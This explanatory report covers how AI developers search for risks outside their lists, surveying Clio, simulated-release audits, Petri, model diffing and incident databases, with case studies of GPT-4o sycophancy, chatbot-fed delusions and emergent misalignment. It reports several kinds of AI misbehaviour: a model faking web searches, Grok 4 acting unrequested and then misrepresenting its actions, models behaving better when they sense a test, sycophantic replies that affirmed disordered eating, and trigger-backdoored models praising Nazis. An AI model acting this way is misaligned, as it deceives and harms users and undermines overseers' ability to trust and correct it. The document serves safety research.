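OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better way to address manipulation risks than testing before release. That is plausible for a campaign to sway an election, whose effect depends largely on who runs it and how many people it reaches. But the Code lets companies replace measurable tiers with something else only for risks outside the four it specifies, and manipulation is one of the four. Unless the fuller, unpublished version of OpenAI's framework contains tiers for manipulation, OpenAI would need to explain to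 the AI Office why it has none.

For risks beyond the four, OpenAI refers to "structured processes" for identifying risks and to a holistic assessment that draws on its own research, outside experts and governments. It names no other risk that it considered and rejected, so readers cannot tell how widely it looked. Its plan for handling safety incidents may be more useful for finding unlisted risks, because employees, users, regulators or the press could report a harm that nobody had listed. OpenAI will also assess this framework at least once a year, and has promised to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. It made no such promise about the Preparedness Framework in 2025, when it removed the section on unknown unknowns without explanation.

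### Can a company have a duty about a risk it has not foreseen?

A duty limited to foreseeable risks could still cover some unknown unknowns, because a risk can be foreseeable even if nobody foresaw it. In negligence cases, courts usually ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated, so a defendant who never thought about the danger can still be liable. If courts read SB 53 in the same way, a risk that a developer didn't know about could still be legally foreseeable.

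This matters for dangers that outsiders know about but the people who wrote the list do not. If psychiatrists could readily have predicted that chatbots would deepen some users' delusions, a court might decide that a company with millions of users should have consulted one. The duty would still not cover a danger from an interaction that no specialist had imagined, and it is hard to see how a law could fairly punish a company for failing to manage it.

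A foreseeability standard has a practical weakness even for the first kind. Someone has to decide what was foreseeable, usually after the harm, when it looks more obvious than it did before. Until then, the company decides for itself, and the people deciding are the same ones who overlooked the risk. A company may even prefer not to look for new dangers, since finding one would leave a record that it knew.

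A duty to search for unlisted risks is easier to check than a duty to identify them, because nobody can recognise an overlooked risk until somebody has thought of it. An inspector can check whether a company consulted outside experts, studied near misses and gave testers time to explore, whether or not they found anything. The EU Code comes closer to this kind of duty than SB 53 does, because signatories must carry out the steps and document them. A company could still go through the steps lazily, but an inspector can recognise a lazy search.

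### Should the list be short?

The companies have a reasonable defence of short lists. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that safety frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. These roughly match OpenAI's five criteria, minus measurability. Companies manage other risks through other policies. A framework adds scrutiny that can go as far as halting a model's development, and a company that applied it to every complaint about a chatbot would either release nothing or stop taking the procedure seriously.

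The Forum adds that sorting risks by severity lets companies put in effort in proportion to the stakes. It also thinks the risks in current frameworks suit the methods of safety engineering, such as fixed thresholds and tests of whether safeguards work. A vaguer category, like harm to society, would be much harder to handle with these methods.

Limited staff is another argument against adding categories, though the Forum doesn't make it. The EU Code's drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk, by a team with both technical skill and knowledge of the subject. Adding ten categories could require ten more teams or lead to less thorough work on biological weapons.

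Stelling and colleagues reply that in other high-risk industries, a company would treat the search for unknown hazards as part of identifying risks, alongside its list of known ones. They suggest that the search could start with just a literature review. The comparison has limits, which they partly accept by calling their criteria aspirational. Other industries developed their practices over decades, largely by learning from accidents. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that a nuclear power station has one clearly defined use, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. This range of uses makes a thorough search harder for an AI company, but it also makes it more likely that a list of three or four categories omits a risk.

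The case for short lists is strongest when deciding which risks to test in depth. It gives no reason to avoid searching more widely, and the Forum does not claim otherwise. The Forum reports that some developers already study how people use released models, or consult experts in fields outside the current list, and it recommends judging any new risk they find by the same four features. A company that evaluates four categories before a major release could give a fifth team the same 20 days to explore the model freely, and would add to its list only if that team found a risk that belonged on it.

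## How do developers search for risks nobody has named?

Developers have looked for unnamed risks by studying how people already use their models, having testers or other AI models examine a new one, comparing it with its predecessor, and gathering reports and opinions from outside the company, as OpenAI did with its Preparedness Challenge. Much of this work dates from 2025 and 2026. The published searches have found many unfamiliar behaviours, most of them minor, and hardly any new kinds of severe harm.

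### Sorting conversations without a list of topics

People's conversations with a chatbot are the best record of what they use it for, but there are far too many to read, and many are private. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to sort them in four stages:

1. To extract the topic, Claude writes a short summary of what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out private details.
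2. To cluster the conversations, software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then assigns each summary to whichever of k groups has the nearest average.
3. To label a cluster, Claude reads a sample of its summaries and writes a title and a description.
4. To arrange the clusters, Claude gathers them under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen subjects and work down to thousands.

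Clio doesn't need a list of topics in advance, but analysts choose the number of clusters and the question each summary answers. That question strongly affects which conversations are grouped together. If every summary records the task a user wanted done, users who sound more distressed each week will probably not end up in the same cluster.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. They supplied 20 broad headings and had Clio sort its clusters of conversations into them. Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right heading, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects it got 84%, partly because Claude was reluctant to write convincing examples and partly because some headings overlapped. Both tests measured how well Clio sorted conversations under supplied headings, which is easier than discovering new ones. When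 Clio made up its own headings, the researchers judged the results sensible but gave no comparable score.

Clio's best-known find was a large cluster of conversations, spread across many accounts, with requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, and a reviewer reading them one at a time would have seen only people asking for keywords. Investigators concluded that someone was running the accounts together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

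Anthropic has also used Clio to look for unknown unknowns, for example before the 2024 US elections and after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned. So in the published cases, Clio found new patterns of known kinds of misuse.

Clio cannot find a single extreme case, because it needs many similar conversations to form a cluster. In ordinary research runs, Anthropic also deletes small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private Clio's output is, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size. Anthropic lifts this limit for safety investigations, in which a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. But even they see only the conversation, not what the user does afterwards.

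### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

Clio can reveal a harm only after people have started using the model. OpenAI now also uses real conversations to look for problems before a release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and an automated auditor searches the replies for misbehaviour that is not on OpenAI's list. The researchers add anything important to the list and estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. After the release, they repeat the measurements on real traffic and check for misbehaviour missing from the list.

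The researchers tried this audit on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They know of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT from that period, which they call "calculator hacking": GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. They ran the audit in retrospect and found that it would have caught this before release. The result is encouraging, but it is a single success with a fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

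Researchers found it harder to estimate how often calculator hacking would occur than to detect it. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real settings.

Models have trouble telling the method from ordinary use. This is an advantage because a model that notices a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from tests, it labelled about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from each conventional evaluation.

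Old conversations are a poor guide to rare failures and new abilities. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before release using only typed conversations, it could not have discovered that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice.

### People without a script

People discovered GPT-4o's voice imitation while talking to it. In this kind of open-ended red teaming, testers try whatever occurs to them and follow up anything odd. They check whether they can make it happen again, then write a description that the developer can turn into a scored test. Testers can recognize a problem without a scoring rule, for example when they hear the model reply in a voice like their own.

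The main reason to bring in outside testers is that what people notice depends on what they know and what they use the model for. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher outside the big AI companies complains of sloppiness and overselling in Anthropic's models. The researcher adds that these faults are probably more common and more visible in work like their own, which often involves very hard tasks with results that are difficult to check. Someone who used the same models to plan holidays might never notice these faults.

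Human testing is also limited in scale and duration. If 100 people each have 50 conversations with a model, they have about a 5% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Testing lasts days or weeks, so it may miss harms that develop over months of daily use. Few testers will be as lonely or unwell as some of the people who later use the product.

### One model exploring another

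Anthropic argues that models can now behave in more ways than researchers can test by hand. In October 2025 it released Petri, a free tool that automates much of this testing. A person writes a "seed", a short description of a situation, in ordinary language. A model called the auditor invents a user and a setting to fit the seed, holds a long conversation with the model under test, and makes up the results of any tools that model uses. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript on a fixed list of behaviors, such as deceiving the user. Researchers then read the transcripts that seem most interesting.

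Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) enlarged the set of seeds from 111 to 181. It ran each model through every seed with two different auditors, and had judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI score the resulting 362 transcripts per model. xAI's Grok 4 scored badly for deceiving users. Researchers who read its transcripts found that it would do something nobody had asked for, then misrepresent what it had done when questioned. The judges had scores for both behaviours, but the researchers found the connection between them by reading the transcripts.

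At Petri's launch, Anthropic also described models that tried, without being asked, to expose apparent wrongdoing by simulated organisations (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This finding was not entirely new, because Anthropic had already studied such whistleblowing for its Claude 4 system card, using earlier auditing tools.

The seeds are the main limit on what Petri can find. When Anthropic writes seeds, it spends most of the time brainstorming, with help from real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues. The current version, described in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, includes a seed about flattering a user who is having a manic episode. That test is useful, but whoever wrote the seed had already thought of the danger. The auditor improvises, so it can find problems nobody planned for, though probably not far from the situation in the seed.

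To make the situations more realistic, Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor. Claude models then said about half as often that they were being tested, and several models took less unrequested action. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that unrequested action had likely fallen because the opportunities to misbehave had become so inconspicuous that some models missed them. A better score therefore doesn't always mean that a model is better behaved.

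Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK government's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) also uses a model to create the tests. A "scientist" model is given a random selection of tasks from a collection that starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting. It generates a new kind of task, writes the code to run it, and discards the task if it is too similar to existing ones. The model under test then attempts the task several times, and a program or another model marks its answers. The task joins the collection, and the cycle repeats.

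When GPT-4o was used both to invent tasks and to attempt them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents a task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues, but when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it left "dog" in. Human reviewers considered 92% of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic marking, though less so on very difficult tasks.

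About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search was far from finished. The choice of scientist also made a large difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 tasks, including one to design a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several models as scientists. The method looks for abilities and mistakes rather than dangers, so someone still has to work out whether a newly discovered ability could hurt anyone.

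### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Programmers reviewing an update to a large program usually read only the lines that changed. Researchers have started to look for changes between AI models in a similar way, so they do not have to decide in advance which behaviours to examine.

Most simply, developers give two models the same questions and look for differences in the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 real questions from a public collection of chats. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a model summed up each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge then checked whether each sentence held for 500 new pairs of answers.

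Researchers found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A newer preview used tables in 13.9% of its answers, against 0.7% for the stable version, and wrote about twice as many equations. They also found harmful advice in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on risky financial advice, although the difference appeared in only 3.4% of the pairs.

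Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that compares two models by choosing its own questions. It is told to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. The agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused a request about weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm. It also found that when asked for a story about a brave person in a given profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and very often named him Elias Thorne, which probably nobody would have thought to test for.

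Both methods failed to detect that a model had been trained to assume every user was a woman. The assumption never showed in the model's answers to Kempf and colleagues' questions. Google DeepMind's agent, which could ask anything, reported true but unrelated differences, such as shorter answers. The researchers attribute the failure to the specially trained model, because its other changes were more noticeable. They may be right, but a dangerous change in a real model could also occur alongside more noticeable harmless ones.

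Researchers can also compare what happens inside two models. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) looks for internal patterns, called features, that only one of the two has. One feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B controlled whether the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. They found this feature in all five attempts. Anthropic calls the feature the kind of "unknown unknown" that ordinary tests can miss, but chose which models to compare because of earlier reports that a Chinese model refused to discuss such subjects. A comparison can flag thousands of features, perhaps only a small fraction of which correspond to real risks.

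For rare behaviours, the interpretability company Goodfire proposes exaggerating the effect of an update. A language model gives every possible next word a score and tends to choose words with high scores. Goodfire's method replaces the score with

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

where "before" and "after" refer to the training update, and α is a positive number that the researcher picks. If the update raised a word's score from 1.0 to 1.2 and α is 5, the amplified score is 2.2. A habit that the update made slightly more likely can then become common enough for someone to notice, although its frequency in the exaggerated text does not show how common it is in practice.

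When the two scores in the formula are equal, their difference is zero and there is nothing to amplify. Any comparison of an old and a new model will therefore miss a problem that both have to the same extent, such as deepening some users' delusions.

### Incidents, early signs and experts' opinions

The remaining methods rely on people outside the team that built the model. Several AI companies publish misuse reports, in which their investigators describe banned accounts and what the users were trying to do. Incident databases cover more companies and more kinds of harm. Editors of the AI Incident Database, for example, take news stories and other reports of harm involving AI, combine those about the same event and add labels. A developer can check these records for harms it has no test for.

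*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) surveys existing catalogues of AI risks, including some that researchers built from reported incidents and one that drew on horizon-scanning workshops and a literature review.

Incident records omit harms that have not happened yet and harms that nobody reported or connected with AI. They also depend on what journalists find interesting. A single death linked to a chatbot will make the news, but a slight loss of skill among a million office workers may not. When reports of a harm increase, it is often unclear whether the harm has become more common or has only attracted more attention.

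Horizon scanning means systematically collecting early signs of change, before there is enough evidence to measure a trend. Scanners read widely, record anything that might matter and meet regularly to discuss whether separate signs suggest the same change. A scanner might have recorded cheaper voice cloning, a worried post by a bank's fraud team and an odd court case before criminals ever used a cloned voice to get a password from a help desk. None of these signs would have proved much alone. Scanning produces a list of things to watch, most of which will never become a problem.

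Developers can also survey experts using the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer questions separately and anonymously, so that nobody defers to the most senior person. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. To find unnamed risks, the coordinator has to ask an open question in the first round, such as what harm a talking model could do that no company tests for.

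Delphi surveys tend to bring experts closer to agreement, which is useful for estimating the odds of a known event but can be a drawback when searching for unnamed risks. If one expert in 30 names a new harm and the other 29 rate it as unlikely because they have never thought about it, it will rank near the bottom. A coordinator looking for unnamed risks should therefore keep the answers that only one person gave.

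There is less evidence about how well these methods work for AI than there is for Clio or model comparison. The Frontier Model Forum lists surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises among the tools for studying severe risks, but mainly for risks already identified. It says some developers also look for unlisted risks, but does not name them or describe anything they found.

### When a new harm gets an old name

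In every method, a person or a model has to classify what the search finds. If all the available categories come from known harms, they can find a new harm and mistake it for a known one.

| Method | Where a new harm can get an old name |
|---|---|
| Sorting conversations | Claude writes a title for the cluster |
| Rehearsing a release | Reviewers decide whether the behaviour fits an existing category |
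| Human red teaming | A tester or the developer chooses a heading for the finding |
| Petri | The judge scores a fixed list of traits |
| Automated Capability Discovery | The scientist discards tasks that resemble earlier ones |
| Model comparison | Software matches or groups similar differences |
| Incident database | An editor chooses a label |
| Delphi survey | The coordinator merges similar answers |

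Tamkin and colleagues present as interesting a cluster about interpreting dreams, consciousness and altered states. The cluster's title would be accurate whether the users were curious students or people losing touch with reality. The researchers also had people check the titles of clusters made from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. The titles were accurate for 96% of these clusters, and the most common fault in the rest was describing the type of harm too generally.

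Anthropic uses the analogy of a bilingual dictionary to explain the same problem in its model comparisons. The French word *dépaysement* means the feeling of being in a foreign country. A dictionary that has to match every French word to an English one might translate it as "disorientation", and an editor looking for new ideas would then miss it.

Putting a new problem in an existing category sometimes does little damage. OpenAI's list now includes both calculator hacking and lying about tools. If an auditor had put the first cases of calculator hacking under lying about tools, OpenAI would still have known that something was wrong, and might have found the cause when that category grew. The damage is greater when the existing category is harmless, such as philosophy or creative writing, because nobody investigates those.

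Developers do not present any of these methods as complete. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's results as leads for people to follow up, and accept that Clio cannot prove that a harm is absent. Clio also forms clusters before it names them, so an analyst can still open a cluster that has a bad title. Anthropic's improved comparison tool has separate sections for features that only one model has, which makes it less likely to match features that don't correspond.

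Anthropic's use of judges from three companies is a more limited answer. According to SiliconANGLE, the company conceded that judges often share an underlying model with the system under test and may inherit its biases. Using judges from different companies helps with that problem, but all three score the same traits, so none of them will have a category for a new harm that those traits don't cover.

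Williams and colleagues have the most convincing reply, because they check after each release whether their list missed an important kind of misbehaviour, which lets a developer find out when its search has failed. But they count a behaviour as new only if reviewers cannot fit it into any existing category, so the check can miss new behaviours that fit a broad category such as lying about tools. It would help if someone regularly read a random sample from each familiar category, including the harmless ones, to check whether the name still fits. Sampling 25 conversations from each of OpenAI's 20 categories and another 20 harmless topics would give 1,000, which a few people could read in a week.

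## Which AI harms arrived without a category, and how were they noticed?

Three problems that came to light in 2025 are a good test of these search methods. In February, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code could make it praise Hitler. In April, an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. During the year, it also became clear that some people were growing dependent on chatbots or losing touch with reality while using them. OpenAI had no launch test designed for any of them, but only the insecure-code result surprised most specialists.

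A harm is unforeseen if nobody responsible for the list of risks had thought of it, and ignored if they had thought of it but didn't act. The best evidence of which it was is what people wrote before the harm occurred, because people who know the outcome tend to remember expecting it. A written warning has to be fairly specific to count, since anyone can predict that AI will have surprising effects. A company receives more warnings than it can test, so an early warning does not prove that the company was careless.

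### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Nine days before the release began, OpenAI had dropped unknown unknowns from its Preparedness Framework. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them, and some of its replies were dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

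By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two accounts within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. During part of training, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

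As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5, even though the scores on each signal are the same. OpenAI had tested the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial.

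OpenAI's scored tests of the combined update generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. The only warning came from some of the experienced staff who talked to the model before release, who said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

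Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Managers reportedly approved it because users of that version came back more often. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, but they spoke after the update had become notorious. On either account, people noticed the problem before release, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers.

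The harm was therefore known and had low priority. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Outsiders had also described much of the mechanism. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants and showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. OpenAI did not foresee that this combination of changes would make the model more sycophantic, but a test for sycophancy could have caught the problem even if nobody predicted its cause.

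OpenAI said it would add a sycophancy test to its launch checks. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B results look good. The second promise is more useful against unlisted harms, because testers might notice a new kind of odd behaviour that a sycophancy test would miss. It is also harder to keep, because managers would have to hold back a version that users like when the only evidence against it is a tester's unease.

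### Emotional reliance and delusions

Some users became emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and others developed or deepened delusions while talking to it. OpenAI noticed the dependence much earlier than the delusions.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, introduced in May 2024, prompted OpenAI's first study of this kind. That August, OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in GPT-4o's system card and reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model. By the end of April 2025, OpenAI had published research on the emotional use of ChatGPT, and the results of a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab were also public. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to both. OpenAI had named emotional reliance and was studying it, but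 had not made this work part of its launch tests.

Users provided one of the first signs of the delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe.

At least one psychiatrist had expected something like this. In a 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that talking to something that seems human, while knowing it is not, might feed delusions. He had no evidence this was happening, but he had described the harm clearly enough for a developer to write a test for it.

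OpenAI took about seven months after the emails to add a category. In May 2025 it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, and listed long conversations among the areas where safeguards needed strengthening. OpenAI updated GPT-5 again on 3 October. Later that month, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that the company's standard safety tests would now cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The tests had covered suicide and self-harm for years, but not delusions such as a user's belief that aircraft were stealing his thoughts.

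OpenAI also estimated how common such conversations were:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit signs |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. At that size, 0.07% would be 350,000 people a week and 0.15% would be 750,000. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

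These estimates are sensitive to detection errors because the signs are rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a condition, and a detector finds every case but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Among a million users, it would flag 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, making the condition look eleven times as common as it is. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and said its figures might change substantially. A detector can also miss people whose messages look ordinary, so the true numbers could be higher.

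The figures also don't show how many crises ChatGPT caused. Some people would have become psychotic without a chatbot, and some of them will mention their symptoms to one. To find out whether ChatGPT makes users worse, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who don't use chatbots, or follow the same people over time.

The updated model did much better on OpenAI's new tests. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the share of acceptable answers on mental health rose from 27% for the August version to 93% for the October one, and on emotional reliance from 51% to 98%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, wrote the rules for an acceptable answer and used AI models to mark the answers. Outside clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the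 time.

Courts are now examining what OpenAI knew. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases whose plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or explained methods of self-harm (National Law Review, 2026, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*). By July there were about two dozen such suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued the company, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints around the same time (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In two of the private cases, the plaintiffs say that months of conversation with ChatGPT gave them psychosis, according to their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

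These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm because publicity and lawyers' advertising also bring in plaintiffs. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that a federal judge let one case go ahead in 2026. But he was deciding whether it should wait for a similar case in state court, and did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

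OpenAI had studied emotional reliance but left it out of its launch tests. An outsider knew about the delusions, but they were missing from the list. They may have been an unknown unknown for OpenAI's leaders until March 2025, but not after the emails arrived. The company released its flattering update a month later without a test for either problem. In its defence, a few dozen strange emails can look trivial to a company with hundreds of millions of users, and the Times found that OpenAI had not seen the scale of the disturbing conversations.

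### Insecure code and the villain

The third case began as a laboratory result. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not told about. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or named leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests. They called this emergent misalignment.

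The frequency of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions the team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, but only 6% of the time to 48 questions chosen in advance, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the better estimate of how widespread the effect was, though even 6% would be far too high for a product.

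When the team trained GPT-4o on secure code, the misalignment did not appear. It mostly disappeared when the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the misalignment, and deceiving the user seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only after a trigger. The model then misbehaved on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

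The discovery was partly luck. Betley's team had trained the insecure models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own habits. When the team asked the models how closely they were aligned with human values, they gave themselves low scores, so the researchers decided to check.

Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler. This is unusually good evidence that the result was unforeseen, because the researchers did not know what had happened. *On Emergent Misalignment*, Mowshowitz's commentary, collects reactions from after publication, when many people online claimed to have expected it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, said he would not have predicted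 it.

A 2023 essay on LessWrong had given a partial warning. It described a "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in Nintendo's Mario games, in which training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. Readers might have expected a model to behave badly under some conditions, but they would have had little reason to expect faulty Python code to be the cause. Evans says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no earlier theory that predicted this kind of generalisation.

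Emergent misalignment was close to an unknown unknown. Researchers had worried about deceptive and malicious AI for decades, but the way it arose here was new. Developers had no reason to test a model on unrelated topics, such as dinner parties, after training it to write code.

### Why does bad code make a model malicious?

About four months later, OpenAI published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. After training on the car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined, which they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in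 the ordinary GPT-4o produced misalignment, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

On this account, a model learns from its original training text how characters of many kinds talk. A general villain is easier to learn than an assistant who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else, because the villain is a familiar character and the assistant would be a very odd one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with persona features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

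Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. Before any harmful training, they measured how close a model's internal response to each of 822 questions was to its internal responses to the training examples. After training, the model gave the most malicious answers to the closest questions. The average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 would mean that malice always fell as distance rose. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as medical advice as code, without changing their content reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. When the researchers only instructed a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

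The two explanations conflict less than Li and colleagues suggest. Distance predicts which questions will get bad answers, while a persona might explain why those answers are malicious rather than just wrong. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicts its later answers. But these predictions came more than a year after the discovery, from researchers who already knew to measure malice.

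Another view is that the training wears away the good behaviour a developer has built in. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since the models that were best aligned at the start deteriorated most. But Wang and colleagues got just as much misalignment from fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the cause as contested, and noted that measured rates of misalignment change substantially when researchers re-score the same answers with a different judge.

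The danger may be easier to reduce than to explain. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code in only two of twelve open models, both very large. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had mostly learned the coding task, and in five of seven cases, stopping training early prevented misalignment while preserving at least 90% of the coding skill. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect in GPT-4o with about 200 harmless examples. They also proposed monitoring persona features as an early warning, because the toxic persona feature's activation sometimes rose before ordinary tests detected a problem.

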